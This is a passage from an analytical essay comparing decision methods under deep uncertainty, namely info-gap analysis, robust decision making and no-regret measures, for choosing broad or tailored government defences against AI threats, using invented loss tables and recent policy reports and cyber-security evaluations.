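Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has attacked info-gap analysis for almost twenty years. His first complaint is that it isn't new. He proved that its robustness calculation is a special case of Wald's worst-case rule, although Ben-Haim's book calls the theory "radically different" from others. For each possible size of error, the planner looks at the worst point in the range, then chooses the option that can survive the largest range. In *Response to burgman and regan*, part of a later exchange with ecologists who use the method, Sniedovich (2014) added that mathematicians had known this kind of model since about 1960 as the "radius of stability".

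His second complaint is more damaging. Under severe uncertainty the best estimate is probably poor, yet info-gap analysis starts from that estimate and moves outwards only until the requirement is no longer met. Values beyond that point have no effect on the answer. Sniedovich gives an example with two investments and a required return of 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the method puts 60% of the money into the first investment. If they are 20 and 20, it puts in 50%, and the robustness score nearly doubles. Someone who has no idea which estimates are right has no reason to trust either answer. Sniedovich also argues that if the estimates are reliable, the uncertainty was never severe.

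In *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (2013), Hayes, Barry and colleagues reject one possible defence of info-gap, that values close to the estimate are more plausible than distant ones. They consider it ad hoc and incompatible with the theory's core premise. A critic's web page, *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), reproduces this passage. Hayes and colleagues want anyone who uses the method to explain why it should give useful answers in that particular case.

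Ben-Haim's side answers both complaints. In the Technion slides, the range of possible error has no upper limit and no known worst case, so the analysis is not limited to a small region in advance. He also argues that his method and the worst-case rule can lead to different choices. The critical web page *When the Info-Gap Spin Goes Marching in!* dismisses this as a diversion from the mathematics, but the invented table supports his claim. Applied to every possible probability of A, the worst-case rule compares 45 with 90 and always chooses the broad defence, while info-gap analysis chooses the tailored one if the requirement is below 42. Sniedovich's proof is still correct because it applies Wald's rule to the size of the tolerable error instead of to the loss.

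The reply to the second complaint is weaker, because an unlimited range doesn't help if the calculation stops at the first failure. How much this matters depends on the options. It doesn't matter when choosing between the broad defence and the one tailored to A, because both do worse as A becomes less likely. Lowering the estimate from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces the robustness of each by 0.1, so their order stays the same.

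As A becomes more likely, the defence tailored to A does better and the one tailored to B does worse. Suppose the planner will accept an expected loss of 70. The defence tailored to A meets this limit when the probability of A is at least 0.25, and the one tailored to B meets it when that probability is at most 0.5. With an estimate of 0.45, the defence tailored to A tolerates an error of 0.2 and the other only 0.05. With an estimate of 0.3, these tolerances swap, and so does the preferred defence. Few people could say with confidence whether an AI threat has a probability of 0.3 or 0.45, so here Sniedovich is right that the method's result mostly reflects the initial estimate.

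Info-gap analysis also protects only against the errors that the planner thought to include. The example varied the probability of A but took the losses as given, and the broad defence's loss of 50 under the unforeseen threat C is a guess. If that loss is really 100, the broad defence's expected loss is 46 even when the estimate of 0.8 for A's probability is exactly right. It would then miss a requirement of 44 that it had seemed to meet comfortably.

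### Whether "good enough across many futures" relies on hidden probabilities

Info-gap analysis and robust decision making, which tests plans in many simulated futures, both tend to favour options that do acceptably well under a wide range of conditions. Mogensen and Thorstad examine this norm, known as robust satisficing, in the form used in robust decision making. They see its appeal, since a policy that is best under the probabilities one favours may be disastrous under others that the evidence doesn't rule out. Rules that use only the most pessimistic estimate have the opposite fault of leaving out all the moderate ones.

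But "a wide range" of futures implies some way of counting them. If the largest acceptable loss is 45, the defence tailored to A is good enough in one future, and so is the one tailored to B. If we instead describe threat A as two threats, fraud by email and fraud by telephone, and the defence tailored to A works equally well against both, that defence becomes good enough in two futures out of four, though nothing in the world has changed. Counting futures this way amounts to treating each as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad note that operations researchers showed in 1972 that the robustness measure those researchers used was equivalent to assuming equal probabilities and scoring every acceptable outcome as 1 and every other as 0.

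Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial answer. A planner can take a set of probability estimates that all fit the evidence and count how many make an option acceptable. If the evidence is too thin to make any single estimate correct, this is more like counting votes than assigning probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many people the argument will persuade, partly because researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists. It also fails when the planner counts futures instead of estimates, because exactly one future will happen.

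The comparison with voting does give Mogensen and Thorstad a reason to ask which options are good enough, rather than which option is best under the most estimates. Suppose 60% of the estimates favour a broad defence and 40% a tailored one. If the broad defence comes in two similar versions, each may be best under only 30% of the estimates, and the tailored defence wins. This doesn't happen if several options can count as good enough under the same estimate, provided that the standard is a fixed level of loss. A limit on regret would move whenever someone added an option. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that some other voting system might work better.

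In the invented table, the planner can choose between broad and tailored defences without counting futures. If the largest acceptable loss is at least 40 but below 90, the broad defence is good enough in every future where a tailored one is, and in at least one more. If the limit is between 10 and 40, the broad defence is never good enough, and only a tailored one can be. The planner doesn't have to give probabilities here but must say how much harm is tolerable, and people who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe may also disagree about that.

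## The case for testing plans against thousands of futures: robust decision making

Analysts use minimax regret and info-gap analysis to choose from a fixed list of options. With robust decision making (RDM), they can also improve the options. They run a plan through a computer model of many possible futures, work out what the failures have in common, change the plan and test it again.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed RDM at RAND, where researchers had argued in the 1980s about the value of combat simulations. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations were for insight, not prediction. RDM puts that distinction to practical use. A simulation too crude to predict who will win may still show that a plan fails whenever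 the enemy's anti-ship missiles work better than expected, as Argentina's did.

Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, recommends starting with the plans, finding out which assumptions each one depends on, and looking for a plan that people can accept even if they still disagree about what will happen. Planners usually work in the opposite order, trying to agree on assumptions about the future before looking for the plan that suits them best. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds a political argument. The Great Acceleration is the past 75 years of unprecedented growth in human activity and its effects on the planet. Lempert thinks some transformation of society must follow, and he argues that basing policy on experts' predictions can undermine public trust when the experts are sure to be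 surprised. That is plausible, though a minister who wants a straight answer may find thousands of simulated futures no more reassuring than a prediction.

### The steps of an RDM analysis

1. Frame the decision. The people involved list their goals, the actions open to them, the uncertainties they can't control, and how all of these affect one another. The last item usually takes the form of a computer model.
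2. Run the plans. Analysts put each plan through the model hundreds or thousands of times, as Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, and change the assumptions each time.
3. Find the conditions in which each plan fails. Failing can mean missing a fixed goal or having too much regret.
4. Weigh the trade-offs. The analysts show which plan does better under which conditions, and the decision-makers judge how likely and how serious those conditions are.
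5. Revise the plans and go back to step 2. A revised plan often includes a rule for changing course if certain warning signs appear.

None of these steps gives a rule for choosing the best option. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, notes that methods of this kind often have no discernible rule for ranking options, which can puzzle philosophers who study decisions. He thinks these methods contribute mainly at an earlier stage, by helping analysts work out which options and futures to compare. RDM is therefore not a direct rival to minimax regret, which analysts can apply to the results of an RDM study if they want a single answer.

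### Finding where a plan fails

The invented loss table can illustrate the third step. In practice nobody would know the broad defence's losses, so let them be g under threats A and B, and g + 10 under C. If p is again the probability of A, with the rest split evenly between B and C, the broad defence's expected loss is g + 5(1 − p). The defence tailored to A still has an expected loss of 90 − 80p, so it does better when g is greater than 85 − 75p. If g is 40, as in the original table, the break-even probability is again 0.6.

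Combining ten values of p, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1, with ten values of g, from 15 to 60 in steps of 5, gives 100 cases. The government's plan to buy the broad defence counts as failing in any case where the defence tailored to A would have a lower expected loss. It fails in 37 of the 100 cases.

Scenario discovery is the search for a short description of such failures. Analysts judge a description by two measures:

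coverage = failures that fit the description ÷ all failures

density = failures that fit the description ÷ all cases that fit the description

A description with low coverage misses many of the failures, while one with low density includes many cases in which the plan works. Here are three possible descriptions of the 37 invented failures:

| Description | Cases that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
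|---|---|---|---|---|
| p is above 0.6 | 40 | 30 | 81% | 75% |
| p is above 0.6 and g is at least 40 | 20 | 20 | 54% | 100% |
| p is above 0.5 and g is at least 30 | 35 | 30 | 81% | 86% |

The second description produces no false alarms but misses 17 failures. The third catches as many failures as the first with half as many false alarms, but adds a second condition. Analysts try to use few conditions because decision-makers have to understand and debate the description.

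With two unknowns, an analyst could see these patterns on a chart. Real models may have dozens, so analysts use an algorithm, usually PRIM. It starts with a box that contains every case and repeatedly removes a thin slice from one side, so that failures make up a growing share of what is left. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for a free software package, uses 882 simulated cases, of which 89 are of interest. The first box contains 45 cases, all of interest, so its density is 100% and its coverage is 51%. But the box sets conditions on six variables, which would be hard to explain to a minister.

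### Arguing about one boundary

In the invented example, the choice between the broad defence and the one tailored to A depends only on which side of the line g = 85 − 75p the values of g and p fall. People can therefore debate that instead of trying to agree on a forecast.

Suppose two officials both think g is about 45, which puts the boundary at p = 0.53. If one gives threat A a 60% chance and the other gives it 90%, both should prefer the tailored defence, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement. If their estimates are 40% and 60%, they need to agree only on whether the true figure is above 53%.

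The line also shows when research into the defences would be more useful than a better forecast. The tailored defence needs p to be above 0.73 if g is 30, but only above 0.4 if g is 55. An official who is fairly confident that p is 0.6 would therefore learn more from a trial of the broad defence than from another panel of forecasters.

Helgeson describes a simplified analysis of Boston's water supply that works the same way. The researchers asked which changes in temperature and rainfall would leave the existing reservoirs with less than a 95% chance of meeting demand in a given year. On a chart of the two variables, a diagonal line separates the climates that are too dry from those that are wet enough. Climate scientists then only need to estimate how likely the climate is to fall on the dry side, which is much easier than forecasting the regional climate in detail.

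Helgeson also describes two drawbacks of this simplicity. The line treats a future in which the reservoirs are 94% reliable the same as one in which they are 50% reliable, because both count as failures. It also comes from testing one particular plan, so it may be less useful for judging others. The first problem is worse for AI threats, where "failure" could cover anything from a loss slightly above the limit to human extinction. Analysts could reduce it by drawing several lines, one for each level of harm, but they would then need more of the probability estimates they were trying to avoid.

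### Revising the plan

Knowing where each plan fails can help planners design a better one. Suppose the government splits its money between the broad defence and the one tailored to A, and the loss under every threat is halfway between the losses from those two plans. The mixture never has the lowest expected loss, but its regret is always half that of whichever pure plan does worse.

Suppose the government will accept a regret of up to 25 units of expected loss. In the same 100 cases, the defence tailored to A stays within this limit 70 times, the broad defence 90 times and the mixture 93 times. With a limit of 20, the figures are 63, 86 and 84, so the broad defence is narrowly ahead. The mixture is a reasonable choice but not clearly the best one, and the case for it assumes that half a budget buys half the protection, which may be false, as with the half-finished vaccine programme.

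Popper similarly says that robust plans in general are more likely to do well enough in many futures than to be the best in many. He also expects them to fail less badly than a plan built for one set of circumstances. That holds in the original loss table, but it isn't true by definition, because a plan can do acceptably in nearly every future and disastrously in the rest. Analysts therefore have to look at how bad the failures are as well as how many there are.

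### A study of weapons for uncertain wars

An air force deciding which bombs and missiles to stockpile has to prepare for conflicts it can't forecast, and a stock that suits one war may be wrong for the next. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) used this problem to show American defence planners how RDM works.

Their simulation used a fast model to allocate the available weapons to targets. The researchers wrapped this model in a scenario generator that explored many thousands of possible futures, each a 20-year series of military campaigns. Simulating a series instead of a single war mattered because weapons used in one campaign are unavailable in the next unless someone replaces them.

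Lempert and colleagues first compared a broad range of weapon mixes, then designed some they hoped would be more robust and stress-tested those. They looked for the scenarios that exposed each strategy's weaknesses. They examined one candidate, labelled "Big+Deter-Mixed", in both a moderate and an extreme scenario.

The researchers found a robust strategy, but its success depended on both the mix of weapons and the rules for restocking after each campaign. They concluded that planners should pay attention to purchase rules as well as to the target stockpile. Comparing the mixes in a single war would not have shown that restocking mattered.

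Something similar could plausibly happen in AI defence. A government might begin with a sensible split between broad and tailored measures, then pay for a specific countermeasure after each new attack. After several years it would have a collection of tailored defences that nobody had planned. An analysis of only the first year's budget would not reveal the problem.

However, the study was a proof of concept. It showed that analysts could apply RDM to a defence problem and learn from it, but it did not show that a force equipped this way would do better in real wars. Lempert and colleagues also had an advantage that planners for AI threats lack, because armed forces know a good deal about what a given missile does to a given target.

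### Proposals to use RDM for AI

Nobody appears to have published an RDM study that compares broad with tailored defences against AI threats. Some people, mostly in the AI safety community, have proposed using the method for AI policy more generally.

One proposal is to build an agent-based model, a simulation in which governments, companies, campaign groups and ordinary users each follow their own rules and affect one another. Analysts could vary the rules to see, for example, what happens when superintelligent AI arrives quickly and without effective regulation. The proposal is presented as a rough and preliminary sketch, and it leaves open the hardest part, how the simulated actors should behave.

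A more detailed proposal from 2026 is for a shared model that could generate tens of thousands of futures, and a consultancy to adapt it for individual think tanks. Its author gives the example of a crisis over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. Three forms of Chinese action and four possible outcomes for the chip factories already make twelve combinations, without counting the possible responses of the American and Dutch governments. (The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce the chips.) There would be too many scenarios for a committee to write out by hand. The author knew of nobody doing this kind of modelling for AI governance.

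The author raises a good objection to this same proposal. Think tanks that work separately make different mistakes, so when one is caught unprepared, another may not be. If they all start from one model, they may all overlook the same thing. The author thinks the risk is worth taking and suggests that the think tanks coordinate to reduce it.

The main obstacle to applying RDM to AI defences is the difficulty of credibly linking spending to harm. To simulate a ransomware attack on hospitals, for example, a modeller has to estimate how much offline backups reduce the loss, and there is little good evidence for such estimates. Running the model many times doesn't improve a bad estimate, but varying the estimate across a wide range does show whether it matters.

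The US Air Force faced the same difficulty when RAND helped it consider RDM for long-term investment decisions. In *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (2019), Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues describe a workshop where participants worried about whether suitable models existed, how realistic they were, and whether the service had the staff to use them. The researchers recommended starting with a mostly qualitative trial, partly because models that cover emerging technologies such as AI might not exist, and suggested choosing a problem that a team could finish in 8 to 12 months.

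A qualitative trial for AI defences could use the effectiveness profiles from the first section. Analysts would rate each defence as strong, moderate or weak against a long list of threats, then look for what the weak ratings have in common. They might find that every affordable package fails when an attacker already has a trusted employee's password, which would be useful to know even without any probabilities. AI-assisted fraud would be a better subject for a first quantitative study than an AI takeover, because at least some data on fraud losses exist.

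### Who chooses the futures

Modellers most commonly report an RDM result as the share of futures in which a plan succeeds, and this figure depends heavily on which futures they included. In the invented example, the broad defence did worse than the tailored one in 37 of 100 cases. A modeller who thought poorly of broad defences might drop every value of g below 40. The broad defence would then do worse in 27 of the remaining 50 cases, raising its failure rate from 37% to 54%.

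The boundary between the two defences stays at g = 85 − 75p in both versions because it depends on the losses, not on which cases were selected. This is a good reason to report boundaries and to be wary of counts. But the boundary moves if a value the modeller treated as fixed turns out to be different. If the tailored defence leaves a loss of 30 under threat A instead of 10, the boundary becomes g = 85 − 55p, and with g at 40 the tailored defence is better only if p is above 0.82.

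The choice of futures can also be political. According to Popper, every branch of the military has to approve the scenarios the Pentagon uses to plan its forces, which is a slow and costly process. Once the list exists, nobody wants to reopen it, because a new scenario might make some branch's favourite programme look bad. Uncertainties that didn't make the list then drop out of the discussion, which defeats the purpose of having scenarios. Companies and agencies with AI defences to sell or protect would have the same incentive to resist new scenarios.

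Supporters of RDM have two answers. They can include futures that match the beliefs of every group with a stake in the decision, so that each group can see how its preferred plan does in the futures the others expect. They can also use a computer to look for counterexamples. In an early study of climate policy, RAND researchers tested carbon taxes and technology subsidies in 1,611 futures, using a model with 30 uncertain inputs. They found that taxes alone did best when climate damage was small and few obstacles slowed the spread of new technology, and that a combination of taxes and subsidies did best otherwise. Because they had studied only a few of the inputs closely, they had an algorithm search the rest for plausible futures that would contradict this conclusion. It ran for most of the time they spent writing up the work and found none.

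That is a much tougher test than most policy forecasts get, but the search can only find futures that the model can represent. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a government could buy both tailored defences for the price of the broad one, and that the pair would leave a loss of 10 under A, 10 under B and 90 under C. If the modeller has never thought of C, the pair will beat the broad defence in every future the computer generates, however many there are.

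Planners can expose this weakness only by adding an unnamed threat, C, to the model and guessing how each defence would perform against it. With the original losses for the broad defence, the pair of tailored defences still has the lower expected loss unless the chance of C is above 43%. But its worst loss is 90, compared with 50 for the broad defence, and a planner who had tested the pair only against A and B would have expected a loss of 10 whatever happened.

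## The case for starting with measures that pay off whatever happens

Robust decision making takes a model, trained analysts and many months of work. A government that lacks these resources can still start with measures it would want anyway. Offline backups, for example, are useful to a hospital even if no criminal ever uses AI to attack it. Supporters of this approach would buy such measures before debating forecasts.

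### A test for no-regret and low-regret measures

A no-regret measure is worth its cost in every future considered. A low-regret measure costs little in the futures where it is not needed. To tell them apart, a planner can ask whether the measure would be worth its cost if the feared threat never came. If it wouldn't, the buyer loses the difference:

shortfall = cost of the measure − harm it prevents anyway

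A no-regret measure has no shortfall, and a low-regret measure has a small one. How small it must be is a matter of judgement, so people who agree on the figures can still disagree about whether a measure is low-regret.

In the loss table, one of three threats always arrives, so it needs an extra column for a quiet future in which none does. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that each defence costs 8 units and that in this quiet future the broad one still prevents 10 units of harm from disk failures and everyday crime, while the tailored one prevents none. The other columns show 100 minus the losses in the original table.

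| Defence | Cost | Harm prevented in a quiet future | Under A | Under B | Under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 8 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Tailored to A | 8 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 10 |

The broad defence is a no-regret measure because it prevents more than 8 units of harm in every column. The defence tailored to A has a shortfall of 8 in the quiet future, but it could still be a good purchase. If A and the quiet future are the only possibilities, buying it is better than buying nothing when A has more than about a 9% chance (8 ÷ 90).

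"Regret" means something different here than in minimax regret. Minimax regret compares an option with the best alternative, while the no-regret test compares it only with doing nothing. A government can therefore buy a no-regret measure and still end up 30 units worse off than with the best alternative if A arrives. If A and the quiet future are the only possibilities, the tailored defence has the better expected result once the chance of A is above 25%.

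### Twenty-three recommendations for automated AI research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, responded in August with 23 recommendations that it calls low-regret. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) accept that AI companies are automating more of their research, but they are less sure how much this will speed up progress, how dangerous it will be, or whether slowing it down would do more good than harm.

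They therefore looked for policies that make sense despite these doubts. Each one should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
- avoid systematically putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
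- avoid creating a new regulatory system that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

The third criterion is the low-regret test, and the others cover side effects that a simple cost-benefit comparison might miss. Fist and colleagues think all 23 recommendations meet all five criteria, but the case is much stronger for some than for others.

The case for starting with software hardening is one of the strongest. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, supports two large projects. Operation Patchlight would be a three-year national effort to use AI to find and fix flaws in open-source software before attackers exploit them. The Great Refactor would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of critical open-source code into memory-safe Rust. Criminals exploited flaws in this code long before they had AI,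 so both projects would be useful even if AI never did any research. Fist and colleagues expect the Great Refactor to save billions of dollars. The saving depends partly on how much testing the new code needs, since a faulty translation could break the programs that rely on it.

They also want the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system for pathogens. They concede that experts dispute whether AI will help novices make biological weapons, and that the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025. But an early-warning system also detects natural outbreaks. Suppose, for illustration, that earlier detection would reduce the cost of a $1 trillion pandemic by 1%, or $10 billion. The system would pay for itself if the chance of such a pandemic were at least 0.8% a year, without counting benefits against deliberate attacks.

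The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Department of Commerce that evaluates advanced AI, is harder to judge. The Institute recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year. CAISI doesn't prevent harm directly, so the money is well spent only if its work leads officials to make better decisions. Officials have such decisions to make whether or not AI research becomes fully automated. For example, the government had already restricted the deployment of one Anthropic model, Claude Fable, after its public release.

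Funding CAISI probably meets the third criterion, but it is less certain to meet the fifth. The Institute wants CAISI to place staff inside AI companies and draw up thresholds for unacceptable risk. The thresholds would be guidelines at first, but a later government could make them binding and enforce them selectively.

Another group of recommendations is to fund technology that lets countries check how their rivals are using AI chips. Its main value is in keeping an agreement between them possible. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on this. A good set of test hardware might cost tens of millions of dollars, and much of the money would be wasted if no country ever wanted an agreement to verify, so this is a low-regret measure rather than a no-regret one.

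### Recommendations with contested costs

The Institute also recommends tighter export controls. Fist and colleagues want to stop anyone in China from buying an important class of chip-making machine, and to write limits on exports of the most advanced AI chips into law. They estimate that American companies have about ten times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones, and that tighter controls could raise this to well over a hundred times. An advantage that large would add several months to an American lead of about eight months. They argue that a longer lead would leave more time to build defences and strengthen America's position in negotiations.

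The drawbacks could be large. American and allied companies would lose sales, and the proposed law would have Washington act alone if it couldn't persuade its allies to join. Chinese companies would have more reason to develop their own machines. The controls would also slow the spread of existing AI within China, so they meet the second criterion only if that criterion doesn't apply to China. They would restrict Chinese developers however cautious they were, which is hard to reconcile with the fourth criterion. The US government evidently sees some advantage in selling, since it has approved exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China.

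Export controls may still be worthwhile despite these drawbacks. But showing that requires a view on how much a longer lead matters and how China would react, and the case for a low-regret measure isn't supposed to depend on such disputed forecasts.

Two further recommendations would ensure that the United States has enough electricity for AI and can build enough data centres. Someone who expects AI to bring cures and economic growth would see little to regret in either. Paul Christiano, who wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms, might see extra computing power as making a takeover more likely. These recommendations no longer look low-regret if the planner includes futures in which fast progress is the threat.

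### Resilience across several futures

*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) describes six archetypal strategies and ends with several no-regret steps that could serve as the foundations of a national strategy. A government can take steps like these before it has chosen an overall strategy.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a more ambitious strategy for the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They think the United States should give priority to avoiding a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, however AGI develops, and to keeping the country's long-term options open. Their strategy does not try to win the race to AGI or limit the pace of development.

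The Rideout strategy includes making the AI industry and its infrastructure more resilient, which could easily be a no-regret measure. It also includes developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities, which could cost a great deal and achieve little if the rivals develop something else. A strategy designed for many futures can therefore include measures that don't pay off in all of them.

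Jackson (2026), also at RAND, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience could be a competitive advantage. The paper sets out four scenarios in which AI brings large benefits but also causes harm through accidents, misuse and social disruption. The harm ranges from small in the mildest scenario to far greater than the benefits in the most severe, which still stops short of human extinction. In Jackson's illustration of the two middle scenarios, a country that gets advanced AI later than the leader but suffers 5% less harm eventually overtakes the leader in total net benefit.

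As a hypothetical example of when this works, suppose AI brings each country 100 units of benefit a year, and the leader starts five years earlier.

| Scenario | Leader's yearly cost | Leader's yearly net benefit | Follower's yearly net benefit | When the follower overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small costs | 20 | 80 | 81 | After 405 years |
| Costs just below benefits | 95 | 5 | 9.75 | After about 10 years |
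| Costs just above benefits | 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead from the start |
| Costs far above benefits | 200 | −100 | −90 | Ahead from the start, but losing heavily |

A 5% advantage changes the outcome when costs and benefits are nearly equal, but makes little difference when AI causes very little damage or a great deal. These figures leave out the cost of resilience. If it cost 3 units a year, it would be a poor investment in the first scenario, where it saves 1, and a good one in the others, where it saves between 4.75 and 10. At that cost, resilience would be a low-regret measure. Jackson similarly describes it as a hedge, and thinks it matters less in the scenarios where AI brings a net benefit.

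Jackson also finds that the main American, Chinese and European AI strategies include efforts to reduce risk but don't treat skill at managing it as a source of national advantage. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

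Kapoor and Narayanan gave a practical reason for this emphasis in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A request to a model for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so much of the protection has to come from elsewhere, such as the recipient's email filter. The filter is useful whether the message came from that model, another model or a person.

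Resilience will become less neglected, and extra money for it less valuable, as funders such as the OpenAI Foundation spend more on it.

### What AI-assisted attackers exploited in 2026

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of the weaknesses they listed in their open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, were familiar, such as unpatched software, weak authentication and staff with more access than they need. They asked every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses, and governments to pay for defending essential services that can't afford to defend themselves. The letter includes no sums or deadlines, which makes it hard to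 hold anyone to it.

Three months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It found that attackers were taking software built for authorised security testing and running it with cheap AI models, which let them search exhaustively and work faster than people. But none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and the NCSC found that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

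States exploit the same gaps. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem in the year to May 2026, and that about 75% of them were probably linked to states. In RUSI's account of his speech, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, he complains that far too many significant incidents are still possible because organisations lack the fundamentals.

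An organisation that had patched its software and limited access for ordinary security reasons would also have stopped most of the new attacks, without having forecast them. This is good evidence for starting with no-regret measures.

However, the NCSC can judge only the attacks it knows about, so its evidence would miss any stealthy attacks that had already succeeded. Current tools are noisy and easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that future ones may not be.

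The finding also describes what good practice achieves when people follow it, and the victims often hadn't. Suppose that good practice stops 95% of attacks and that half of all organisations follow it. If attackers choose targets at random, 52.5% of attacks succeed. A campaign that raised the share following it to 60% would cut this to 43%, a reduction of less than a fifth. A government would be buying the campaign rather than the practice itself, so it might do better to pay for staff and replacement systems at hospitals and water companies than to issue more advice.

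### Why people leave no-regret measures undone

Many organisations lack good security, which is odd if it pays for itself. One explanation is that others receive much of the benefit. A software supplier that improves its security protects thousands of customers but pays the whole bill. Another is that the improvement has larger downsides than it seems to, because replacing an old system may interrupt a service that people depend on. A subsidy could help in the first case, but in the second the measure may not qualify as no-regret.

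These measures also take staff time. The August letter called on organisations to treat cyber defence as an incident and put it ahead of everything except critical business operations. A small water company that did this for months would have to put off other useful work, perhaps including repairs that protect it from floods or equipment failure.

The Institute for Progress list has a similar problem. Besides recommending more money for CAISI, the Institute gives it a role in six other recommendations, including risk guidelines, verification technology and rules for protecting AI models from theft. The tasks may each be cheap, but the same few experts would have to do many of them. The Institute regards $84 million as a minimum and expects that managing a response to automated AI research would require much more.

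A planner with a list of no-regret measures therefore still has to rank them and compare them with tailored measures that fail the no-regret test but might prevent more harm. That comparison requires the estimates of probability and effectiveness that the planner hoped to postpone.

### The politics of the label

The low-regret label helps people with different views of AI to cooperate. Someone who thinks automated research is mostly hype can support better software security for the same reasons as someone who thinks it could end in disaster. But the label also implies that a policy has no serious costs, which puts opponents at a disadvantage and gives advocates a reason to apply it to policies whose costs are in dispute, such as export controls. Several signatories of the August letter also have a commercial interest, because they sell the defensive AI tools they recommend. That doesn't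 make their advice wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence that the tools are worth their price.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building up their ability to act later. They argue that some policies can reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation. But they also argue that if governments accept that transformative AI may arrive in the near or medium term, "virtually anything" that even slightly improves the odds of a good transition will be worth its cost.

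That second argument has little to do with low regret, because it depends on the threat being real and enormous. If a catastrophe would do a million units of damage, a measure that costs 8 units is worthwhile as long as it lowers the probability by at least one in 125,000. Nobody could detect an effect that small, or even be sure that the measure didn't raise the probability instead. Supporters who call a policy low-regret should have to estimate what it would cost and achieve in the quiet future, and state who would pay.

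### Attacks that get past good practice

A week after the NCSC's November report, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test in which good security practice did not keep AI models out. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

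KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a news report on the test, adds that the network followed many cyber defence best practices. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all twelve runs, at a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. The NCSC cautioned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It also expects such attacks to be detectable, so monitoring and a quick response would still help.

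Even so, the NCSC thinks that comparable capabilities will probably reach freely downloadable models during 2027, and that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely to be out of date. It wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours instead of days and to take offline any that they can't patch or monitor. This is the same kind of advice as before, but following it will take more resources. The number of patches is also growing. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, as Martin reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Defenders can't just hand the work to AI, because they can't yet use it as freely as attackers can, as Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September, according to Martin's *AI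 is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

For the worst threats, cheap broad measures may only provide more time. Fist and colleagues suggest that greater resilience could raise the level of risk at which slowing AI development becomes necessary, which implies that some level of risk would still make slowing necessary. If a country in the invented example can't survive a loss above 20, the broad defence won't save it from A, even though that defence is a no-regret measure. The country would need the tailored defence or a way to prevent A.

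## The case for waiting or building in stages: real options

A government that may need a tailored defence can wait for more evidence before buying it, or pay for a small part now and decide about the rest later. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make or enlarge an investment after learning more. The term comes from finance, where an option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy something at a fixed price. Either kind of option can be worth paying for even if the holder never uses it.

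### Why waiting raises the bar

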